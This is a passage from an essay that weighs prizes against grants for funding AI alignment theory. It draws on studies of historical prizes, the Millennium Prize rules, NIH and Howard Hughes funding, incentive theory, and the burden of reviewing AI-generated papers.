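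A prize can also raise invention in one field by drawing people away from another. Brunt and colleagues tracked inventors who appeared repeatedly in the records and found no significant tendency to switch into prize categories. In the working paper, they concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents. In the published study, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they concluded instead that it could explain only part of the increase. They also acknowledge that inventors may have delayed their work until the year in the rotation when their category was eligible for prizes, or patented more of it because they were about to show it in public.

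Patents held by people who never entered the contests also rose. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors across the country learned from the published list which problems were worth solving. If so, a sponsor can get some of a prize's benefit just by choosing a good problem and announcing it.

Other prizes had less influence. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards offered by the Royal Society of Arts in London, reports that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. For a time, the society refused to reward patented inventions, whereas agricultural inventors could have both a patent and a medal. Alignment theorists have no such market for their ideas, so a prize should be less likely to miss the best work. But a medal is worth having only if people respect the judges. The Royal Agricultural Society earned that respect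 partly through trials that cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and a new sponsor can't expect it at the start.

### Do researchers follow prizes?

Most scientific prizes today are retroactive. They can have induced the work they reward only if researchers were hoping to win them, but they may persuade other people to take up the subject. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, tested this with 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

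The study then matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had won no prize. In each of the ten years before the award, the two groups grew at statistically indistinguishable rates on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers. Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched ones and receiving 33% more citations. They also had 37% more new entrants and 47% more of the most highly cited scientists in their discipline.

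Extra funding does not seem to explain the gap. Jin and colleagues could trace grants from the US National Institutes of Health for 2,853 of the topics, and these stayed roughly level after the prize. After adjusting for other features of the prize, they found that prize money was associated with only about 2% more growth in citations. A prize for research that was one standard deviation more recent was associated with almost 15% more.

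The matching rules out the possibility that committees simply choose topics already growing faster than others, but committees may still recognise promise before it shows up in publication counts. Suppose a committee honours the inventor of a new technique that everyone in the field is discussing but few have yet used in a paper. The topic's past growth would look ordinary, even though it was going to take off without the prize. Prizes attracting people to young fields could explain the strong association with recent research, but so could committees being good at spotting such fields. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as non-causal. Comparing winners with finalists who narrowly lost would be a better test, though still an imperfect one.

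Even if the effect is real, part of it may come from researchers switching topics. That would be a loss for science if the topics they left were equally valuable. But a sponsor who believes that too few people work on alignment theory could offer a prize solely to draw researchers from other topics.

### Why science moved from prizes to grants

Prizes were a common way to fund basic research in the eighteenth century, and grants are the usual way now. If sponsors at the time learned from experience that grants worked better, a modern sponsor should hesitate before going back. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that they did. In *Patterns of Patronage* (1998), he used a historian's survey of 135 eighteenth-century scientific societies to see who had preferred which method. He counted prizes and medals as paying for results, and salaries, pensions and expeditions as paying for effort. By this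 measure, 47 societies paid for results and 20 paid for effort, including 15 that did both.

All five societies that paid only for effort had support from a national or provincial government. Hanson fitted a statistical model to the data and used it to predict how a purely scientific society would pay if its one patron were a non-local government without a single ruler, which is roughly how states fund science today. If such a society paid for either results or effort, the model predicted an 83% chance that it paid only for effort. With a private patron instead, the chance fell to 4.5%. Hanson suggests that grants may have won because such governments became the main patrons of science, and not because grants were better.

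He explains the governments' preference by saying that they gave in to the leaders of scientific societies, who wanted more control over the money than prizes for stated results gave them. When the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science proposed prize competitions in 1831, its leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. In Paris, Baron de Montyon left the Academy of Sciences a large sum in 1820 for two annual prizes, one for making industrial processes healthier and one for improving medicine or surgery. The Academy got royal permission to depart from his will and spent some of the money on grants, which it still called prizes to avoid legal challenges.

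Other historians see the Paris case as a sensible reform. Marginal Revolution's *The first recorded scientific grant system?* (2023) reports that the Academy had been unable to support promising researchers who were not yet well established, and that it used Montyon's money to turn large prizes into smaller "encouragements" for more people. The process was informal, and the Academy did not print the names of early recipients in its journal, but it apparently avoided corruption. Historians also point out that laboratory equipment was becoming expensive, so scientists without their own money could not compete for prizes. Hanson accepts that this may have played a part, and *Prizes versus Grants* quotes a newspaper article that gives as reasons both the cost of equipment and staff and the convenience of grants for officials and scientists.

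The data are insufficient to choose between them. Only five societies paid for effort alone, and Hanson assumes that patrons influenced how societies spent money, but a society's spending habits may also have attracted certain patrons. He concedes that governments might have preferred grants because grants were better for the public. But the equipment argument applies only weakly to a theorist, who mainly needs time and a salary. The move to grants is therefore poor evidence against prizes for theorems, although a theorist without savings still faces the problem that the Academy's encouragements addressed.

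### The Millennium Prizes

Mathematics is the closest match to alignment theory, since its results are theorems and definitions and mathematicians usually eventually agree on whether a proof is right. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, though the institute can relax this condition if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. Over at least the next two years, the solution must survive rigorous examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If it does, the institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, before deciding whether to pay.

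The institute has complete discretion, gives no explanations and keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. Its freedom to refuse a prize deters researchers less than Harrison's experience would suggest, because the whole profession would know if it withheld one for a sound proof.

One rule is meant to keep the institute from paying the full prize for a technicality, a risk that any sponsor of theory faces. For five of the seven problems, a counterexample earns the full prize only if the institute thinks it effectively resolves the question. If a small change to the problem's wording would avoid the counterexample, its author may get a small award from other funds. A similar rule would have protected a sponsor who had offered money for the circuit conjecture that ARC later dropped.

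The institute also gets most of its checking done for free. It accepts no direct submissions and expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable", because many mathematicians care about these problems. The natural latents conjecture had no such audience, and a grant was paying one of the two people who found the flaw in its first published proof. A sponsor who copies the Millennium rules for a little-known conjecture will probably have to pay referees, unless a computer can check the result.

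Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the first 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman, who had been working on related questions since the 1990s, posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years checking it and writing out the details. When the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, he turned it down, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did. Under its current rules, the institute will pay special attention to earlier work on which a solution crucially depends, and may include whoever did that work in the award.

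AI changed the pace in 2026. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed news that somebody had "apparently" settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). The institute promised updates but no early payment, and called its process "deliberately unhurried". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

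### Did the million dollars make a difference?

The prize probably had little to do with the proof. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for well over a century before there was any money for it, and solving it would have made anyone famous. Even a mathematician with a one in a thousand chance of success could expect only $1,000 on average, for what might be a life's work. Perelman, the only person the institute had awarded the money to, turned it down. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge from outside, but the publicity was probably worth more to the company than $1 million. AI also helped to settle problems that carried no comparable reward, including the Jacobian conjecture four months earlier.

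The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) gives three purposes for the prizes: to show the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to emphasise the value of working on the deepest of them, and to recognise historic achievements. A prize can serve all three without causing any proofs. The list of problems may also have guided people who never expected to win a prize, as the Royal Agricultural Society's list seems to have done. AI developers looking for an impressive test would have found seven problems with precise official descriptions. That influence is hard to measure, and it is weakest for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians already knew about.

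### Truth or understanding?

In its December statement, the institute calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but is not ready to pay. It expects the route from the announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledges that it wrote the rules when computer checking of proofs was much less developed, but it defends the principles behind them, which it says concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It announces no exception, so the proof still needs a qualifying publication, two years of scrutiny, general acceptance and the institute's own examination. The institute therefore cannot pay before late November 2028.

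The wait would have little point if the $1 million were only for finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, because Lean had settled that within a day. The rules require "general acceptance" and do not mention understanding. When the institute wrote them, the distinction hardly mattered, because mathematicians rarely accepted a long proof until experts had understood it. A computer can now establish that a theorem is true while nobody can explain why, so "general acceptance" could mean either that mathematicians accept the hypothesis as true or that they understand the proof, and the first could happen long before the second.

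Credit also becomes harder to assign. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The institute can divide a prize among several people, but the rules don't cover an AI system that did much of the work. If the sponsor values understanding, the people who eventually explain the proof may also deserve part of the money.

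The Riemann hypothesis is about as well specified as a research problem can be, yet its sponsor had not decided in advance whether it was paying for the truth of a statement or for human insight. A sponsor of alignment theory should decide this before announcing a prize, because the answer depends on how the theorem will be used. If developers want to rely on a guarantee that a training method produces honest models, a computer-checked proof may be enough, provided people understand the definitions and assumptions well enough to know that the theorem applies to real systems. If researchers want to adapt the argument to other training methods, they also need to know why it works.

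The sponsor could pay part of the prize once a computer has verified the proof, and the rest when somebody has explained it well enough for other researchers to use its ideas. The first payment would require almost no judgement, but entrants would have to trust the panel that decides on the second.

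## What do grants do better, and how do they fail?

Grants pay for attempts that may fail, including some that most experts would advise against. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but told him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third project. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the technique would work, and the reviewers began their report on his renewal, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

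*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to ask what makes researchers take such risks. Capecchi believed the NIH would have cut off his funding if he had not produced good data in time. A more cautious scientist would have worked on the other two projects.

### Why tolerate early failure?

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can idle, use a familiar method or try a new one. The person paying sees only successes and failures. The new method is less likely than the familiar one to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better. The worker can therefore try it in the first period, then keep it if it works or go back to the familiar method if it doesn't.

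Suppose a mathematician's familiar method produces a useful result in 60% of periods, while a new method has a 45% chance of being one that works in every period and otherwise never works. Using the familiar method for two periods gives 1.2 results on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the familiar one if it fails, gives 0.45 results in the first period and 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.78 in the second. The total is 1.23, so the new method is worth trying even though it will probably fail.

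If the sponsor ends the grant after a failure in the first period, the familiar method gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 results on average, and the new one gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. A mathematician who wants as many results as possible will choose the familiar method. A large enough bonus for early success has the same effect, because the familiar method is more likely to succeed early.

Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success on its own. It pays for success in the second period, even after a failure in the first. If the new method takes so much work that the worker would otherwise avoid it, the sponsor may even have to pay for an early failure, because that can be better evidence than repeated success that the worker tried the new method. In the example, a first-period failure is about 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one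 (55% against 40%), while two successes in a row are only 1.25 times as likely (45% against 36%). Paying for failure also tempts people to do nothing, so the sponsor has to combine it with a reward for later success.

The sponsor must also commit to both periods. Manso shows that in some cases no series of short contracts will get anyone to explore, because a sponsor that decides afresh each time can't promise to reward patience. But he allows that the threat of ending funding early can be useful if idleness is the bigger problem, because it discourages idleness as well as exploration.

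A prize for a hard theorem also rewards eventual success and does not penalise early failures, much as Manso recommends. But it gives entrants no income or feedback while they work. A contest with a close deadline is worse, since it favours whichever method is most likely to work quickly.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay and colleagues tested Manso's theory by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. An ordinary NIH grant pays for a specified project for about three to five years, and reviewers deciding on renewal are unforgiving of failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, chooses people instead of projects. It typically appoints them for five years, lets them change direction, and gives them two more years of funding if it does not renew their appointment.

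The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The researchers compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards, who still had to find most of their money elsewhere, especially from the NIH. Ordinary biologists would have been a misleading comparison because the institute picks people who are already doing very well. The researchers estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from their highly cited papers, NIH funding and personal characteristics. They then dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled Howard Hughes investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

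By this method, an appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% in the life sciences by 97%. The investigators also changed subject more than the award winners did, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers. The two groups published at similar rates for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five, so a sponsor judging the programme after three years would have seen no benefit.

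The investigators also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 35% and argue that it is hard to explain if the institute simply picks stars. But people who publish more papers usually have more flops too. On comparable estimates, total output rose by about a quarter and flops by about a third, so the extra flops are fairly weak evidence that the investigators took more risk with each paper, and the change in their research topics is better evidence.

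Selection could still explain part of the results. The judges may have recognised scientists who were about to branch out anyway, and the statistical matching can't adjust for what only the judges noticed. Self-selection by adventurous scientists is less likely, because universities nominate the candidates and have few slots. The institute's generous budgets are another possible explanation, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists did. A sponsor cannot tell from this study how much it would gain by offering the same freedom with less money.

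A laboratory experiment that Manso cites avoids both problems. Participants who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success explored more than those on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy. This gives the theory some support, though a laboratory task is very different from years of research.

Longer grants may also do little to encourage risk-taking among researchers without secure jobs. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. An alignment theorist at a small nonprofit has no tenure, and may avoid risky work even on a three-year grant because they will need a job or new funding when it ends.

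### Discipline without a prize

The hope of another grant, which Maurer and Scotchmer think keeps grantees working, is a much weaker incentive when honest work often fails. Suppose a researcher can get one grant of ρ a year, the work costs c and succeeds with probability s, and the sponsor never again funds anyone who does not succeed. Money a year from now is worth a fraction δ of money today. If V is the value of being in good standing, an honest researcher has

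V = ρ − c + δsV.

Idling for a year saves c but gives up the chance of later grants, which is worth δsV. The researcher therefore works if δsV ≥ c, which simplifies to

ρ ≥ c/(δs).

If the work costs c = $50,000 and δ = 0.9, a grant of about $56,000 is enough when honest work always succeeds. If honest work succeeds half the time, the grant has to be about $111,000. If it succeeds 5% of the time, as in the earlier illustration of the theorem, the grant has to be more than $1.1 million.

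A sponsor of work on hard problems therefore can't base renewal on results alone, and has to judge whether the attempt was a good one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute seems to do this at its first review, where investigators say that reviewers mainly look for new projects with uncertain payoffs. That review ended 15.5% of appointments, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the decision depended on output. The second review ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and each additional paper in the most cited 1% raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, twice the effect of an additional paper of any kind. Investigators submit only their five best papers, so they gain little by publishing many minor ones.

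Failed work in theory often leaves evidence that an expert can assess, such as partial results, counterexamples or an explanation of why an approach fails. Alfred and Jeremy found the flaw in the first published proof of the natural latents conjecture. They did not settle the conjecture, but anyone who reads their analysis can see that they worked hard and understood the problem. In a small field, other funders and employers will see it too. Concern for their reputation can therefore motivate grantees to work hard even when their current sponsor has no more money to offer, provided that they publish their failures.

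Renewal can also harm honest researchers. *Science, Interrupted* examines delays in renewing NIH grants. In the two years around a delay, laboratories cut their spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point, mostly by spending less on payroll. Scientists with other grants could offset some of the loss. Salaries are most of the cost of a theory group, so a gap between grants could break it up. The two years of further funding that Howard Hughes offers are partly insurance against this.

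### How well do reviewers choose?

A sponsor that pays in advance has to choose whom to pay, and much of the evidence on how well experts do this also comes from the NIH. Its panels give each application a percentile score, where lower is better, and it funds applications roughly from best score to worst. Among more than 130,000 grants that it funded from 1980 to 2008, those with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even after adjusting for applicants' past work, experience and institutions. The reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

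*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed these data and came to a gloomier conclusion. It covered only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, 58% of its choices would have been in the more cited half, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations at all.

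The two findings are compatible, because averages can differ even when individual results vary widely. They suggest that reviewers can identify weak proposals but have little idea which of the good ones will do best. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they do not show what the rejected applicants would have achieved. They also measure success by citations, which may favor fashionable work. Reviewers in alignment theory probably can't do much better than the NIH's panels, since they have far fewer past successes to learn from.

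### The cost of applying

Writing proposals also takes time away from research. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey of leading US universities in which academics spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals.

Their model explains why the waste grows as grants become scarcer. The sponsor wants the best ideas but can see only proposals. Strong proposals are easier to write about good ideas, so they reveal quality, but only if writing one takes enough work to deter people with worse ideas. Suppose a sponsor funds ten projects and judges proposals perfectly. Each winner must write a proposal so strong that the person with the eleventh-best idea won't try to match it, even though that person would sacrifice research worth as much as their own project to win. With only one grant and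 many applicants, the second-best idea is almost as good as the best, so the winner sacrifices research worth nearly as much as the funded project.

Mistakes by reviewers reduce the effort wasted on grant proposals, because polishing a proposal is less worthwhile when the decision is partly luck. Prestige and promotion increase the waste. If researchers want grants for their careers as well as for the science, the total research they give up to apply may exceed what the programme funds. Shorter forms do not necessarily help. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of one of its application forms, and researchers spent more time on applications than before.

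Gross and Bergstrom suggest drawing lots among proposals that pass a threshold. If 45% of proposals qualify, the waste per funded project is the same as in a competition that funds 45% of them, no matter how few grants are awarded. However, the average funded project is less valuable. Some early evidence comes from a German funding programme, where *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports that holding a lottery before peer review was associated with lower estimated costs.

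Gross and Bergstrom also suggest rewarding completed research, so that people compete by doing research instead of describing it in proposals. This is one of the better arguments for prizes, though too large a prize causes its own waste when many people work on the same problem. Gross and Bergstrom did not estimate their model from data, so it can't show which kind of waste is greater.

### The cost of changing direction

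Most people who could contribute to alignment theory are working on something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied what it takes to get scientists to change topics, using their responses when the NIH set aside money for particular ones. Scientists were much more likely to apply if the topic was close to their existing work, and the amount of money mattered far less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

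According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits the figure but still describes the costs as large. It adds that grants for chosen topics seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the expense.

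Theorists might be cheaper to move to a new field, since they have no laboratories to re-equip, but their years of specialised knowledge may be useless there. Whether it offers grants or prizes, a sponsor will probably do best to look for alignment problems close to what mathematicians, computer scientists and economists already study. A $50,000 prize is unlikely to make anyone change fields, but it might attract someone who already has the right technique.

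### How grants fund alignment theory now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits from neighbouring fields through its Alignment Project, a grant programme backed by governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme has £27 million (about $36 million) and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Those projects would average £450,000 each if they received the whole sum, but AISI is also planning another round. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

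AISI first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. It then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. About 7% of all applicants won a grant, but 59% of those who wrote a full proposal did, so most of the work on full proposals went into projects that AISI funded. The first stage still took a lot of time. If each initial application took a week, the applicants together spent more than 15 years of working time on them. Asking for feasible and actionable projects may also have put off people with more speculative ideas, as the NIH's reviewers are said to do.

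The projects differ in how theoretical they are. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. They are asking, among other things, how an AI's behaviour changes if its designers deliberately make it forget things. Myers's results suggest that funders can afford this kind of move, in which researchers apply their own field's tools to a new subject. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford combine theory with experiment. They are studying a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, and will test whether this makes training easier to predict and steer in practice. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is doing work closer to engineering. It is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

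The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has made a much larger grant to a single organisation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the funder had committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and colleagues had launched only a month before. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this the funder's largest ever AI safety grant. It is also more than Irving and colleagues had hoped to raise.

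Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on a combination of success in hiring and need for compute. Neither condition requires Resolution to prove anything. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, so Resolution spent far less time seeking money than a group that has to apply to several funders every year. But Resolution was new and had no record of its own, so Coefficient Giving had to rely on its opinion of the people and their plan.

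The grant is about 23 times the value of all seven Millennium Prizes together, and nearly 600 times the $274,000 that ARC paid out in its 2022 contest. A prize can buy somewhat more work than a grant of the same size, because entrants also contribute unpaid time, though few theorists can work unpaid for years.

Resolution intends to spend the money on a large team of researchers, paid well above academic and nonprofit rates, and on compute for experiments and for AI systems that help with proofs. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year including compute, the base grant would pay for 43 people for five years. They could work on several connected problems and share unfinished ideas, which rivals for a prize have reason to keep secret. When nobody yet knows what a prize should ask for, they could also spend a year looking for the right definition. Resolution says it may instead find evidence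 of why alignment is hard. A salaried researcher is paid even if that happens, while a prize entrant is paid only if the rules cover such a result.

The size of the grant makes any mistake expensive. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, so there is no second funder to disagree with its judgement. High salaries may also attract theorists who were already working on alignment elsewhere, in which case the grant would add less research than its budget suggests. Resolution says it will pass on only a small part of the money to other groups. The conditions on the last $52 million limit the loss if Resolution can't hire enough people, but not if the people it hires spend years proving theorems that turn out to be useless.

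## What happens to a prize when nobody can specify the solution in advance?

Coefficient Giving could commit $160 million to Resolution without saying which theorems it wanted. A prize-giver has to be more specific, because entrants need to know what will earn the money. It must choose winners by either a precise rule or a jury's judgement. In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney assessed which branches of AI safety suit prizes. He was hopeful about hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips, since a sponsor could demand a working prototype at a given cost and quality. He was pessimistic about alignment because he doubted that anyone could describe a solution, even to a narrow part of the problem, in enough detail to write the prize's terms.

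### Rewarding only what the sponsor can measure

A dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores strongly influenced the economics of precise rules. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents could be right even if teachers respond strongly to money and the tests are accurate.

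Their formal example is a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The contractor takes some pride in the work, so he will put in some effort for a fixed fee and divide that effort as the homeowner asks. In this case the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time.

Suppose a theorist on a salary will happily work 40 weeks a year. The value of the work, in thousands of dollars, is the number of weeks spent finding the right definition multiplied by the number spent proving theorems about it. If the sponsor asks for an even split, it gets 20 × 20, or $400,000 of value. If the sponsor then adds a bonus for each theorem, a week spent on the definition takes as much effort as a week spent on proofs but earns nothing extra, so the theorist spends all the time on proofs.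 The theorist might even work 45 weeks instead of 40, but the value would be 0 × 45, or zero, even though the sponsor paid for more work and got more theorems.

This problem arises even if the theorist doesn't mind risk, so it is separate from the risk that makes prizes expensive. But it depends on the theorist having no preference between the two tasks. Someone who cares about the definition for its own sake would ignore a small bonus, though perhaps not one of $1 million.

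It also depends on the tasks competing for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula, which takes a simple form when the sponsor can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is

a = B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ is the value of that hour, B₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that the extra hour displaces. If an hour of proving is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of conceptual work worth $200 an hour, the best bonus is zero. If proving instead gives the theorist ideas and leads to an extra quarter of an hour of conceptual work, d is −0.25 and the best bonus is $150.

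A prize for a proof used to buy understanding in this way, but it buys less when an AI system finds the proof.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest avoiding the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A sponsor could pay salaries to people who look for definitions and offer prizes to anyone who proves theorems about them. But both kinds of work draw on the same few theorists. A large prize for proofs makes the salaried job less attractive, so one sponsor's prize can pull people away from work that another sponsor is funding. Delaney lists among the general risks of prizes that people may leave more important work to pursue them.

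### Leaving it to a jury

A jury can reject a useless entry that meets the letter of the rules, and it can reward an idea the sponsor never imagined. In a comment on *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (Wildeford, 2022), a reader called Emrik argues for the vaguest possible criteria, which would leave the most to the jury's judgment, on the grounds that people already have valuable ideas and know which are their best, and that detailed criteria make them distort those ideas to fit.

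The drawback, Delaney warns, is that entrants may learn what the judges like to hear and try to look good instead of being good. Peter Wildeford, who was sceptical of the many prizes that effective altruism organisations were launching in 2022, describes two more problems. Sponsors often think they have explained what they want when they haven't, so people waste months on the wrong thing. Entrants can also do good work that the judges don't consider good.

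Researchers will value a prize less if they expect the jury to reject good entries. If they expect it to reject half of them, the sponsor must double the prize to attract the same number of people. The sponsor's expected payment stays the same because it pays half as often, but entrants face longer odds of winning a larger sum and will want more compensation for the risk. They may also notice that the sponsor can use a good idea whether or not it pays. The Clay Mathematics Institute can keep complete discretion over its prizes because mathematicians would notice an unfair refusal, whereas few people could tell whether a jury had been unfair to a new definition of honesty.

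### When a worthless entry pays

The same simple condition describes how both rules and juries fail. Suppose a worthless entry costs k to produce, the prize is P, and f is the chance that the judges accept it. Submitting it is profitable when

fP > k.

If the sponsor's precise rule has a loophole, f is close to 100% for anyone who finds it, so almost any prize is worth claiming. With a jury, f is the chance of fooling the judges. The invented figures below show how small that chance has to be to make trying unprofitable. The first column of odds is based on the earlier assumption that a plausible-looking paper costs $1,000 to write, and the second on the assumption that an AI system can produce one for $100.

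| Prize | Break-even chance if an entry costs $1,000 | Break-even chance if an entry costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% (1 in 20) | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| $2.5 million | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 0.004% (1 in 25,000) |
| $1 billion | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) |

Any committee of human experts is likely to misjudge plausible papers more often than once in 25,000. A large prize for something that people have to judge will therefore attract worthless entries. If 1,000 of them arrive and the judges have a 0.5% chance of accepting each, they will accept five on average and have a 99% chance of accepting at least one. If the prize goes to the first entry that passes, the money may be gone before a real solution arrives.

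The sponsor could ask for a deposit and return it to anyone whose entry wins. A $1,000 deposit would raise the chance of winning needed to break even on the $20,000 prize from 0.5% to about 5%. But an honest entrant with a 50% chance of winning would lose $500 of the deposit on average, and people without savings, whom prizes already deter, would stay away.

### Many papers, few readers

Entries that take little effort to produce are a burden even if the judges never make a mistake, because somebody has to read them. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where many mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). That month's submissions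 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, who do not even referee the papers.

On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected ones, as a stopgap while it improves its tools. Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that this ties the amount of science published to the time of volunteer moderators, even though people who use AI well can now go from a question to a result in days. A prize-giver who limits entries faces the same objection, since the limit applies equally to a productive researcher and someone submitting junk.

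Even a careful organisation with a reputation to protect can release mistakes faster than people can find them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, selected from its attempts at about 4,000 problems. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day and revised 14 others. One of the withdrawn proofs used +1 where the paper's own convention required −1, so a count that should have been zero was not, and the other two relied on the same construction. About 42% of the main results came with Lean material that a computer could check, but readers had to look for such errors in the rest themselves.

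Nine days later the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. It will pay for people to check, understand and extend AI-produced results. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that 719 manuscripts remained after the withdrawals. A commenter posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that OpenAI's share is about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. The amount per paper will be lower, because the money must also cover workshops and conferences.

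At $7,000 per paper, 1,000 entries for a $2.5 million prize would cost $7 million to review, nearly three times the prize. Most bad entries take much less time to reject, but those that need a week of expert attention are the ones that might fool the judges. A sponsor also has less freedom to ignore what it receives, because it asked for entries by advertising the prize and owes entrants a reading. By contrast, the Association for Human Mathematics complained in Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done."

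AI can also help evaluate entries. Delaney suggests that a sponsor might use advanced AI for this later, which would spare experts from assessing grant applications now. If AI gets better at finding errors as fast as it gets cheaper to write papers with, f will fall along with k and worthless entries may stay unprofitable. This is plausible for mathematical errors, since Lean already provides most of what is needed to catch them. It is less plausible for a proposed definition, which can fail to capture the intended concept even if every step is valid.

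### Carving out a problem that a computer can check

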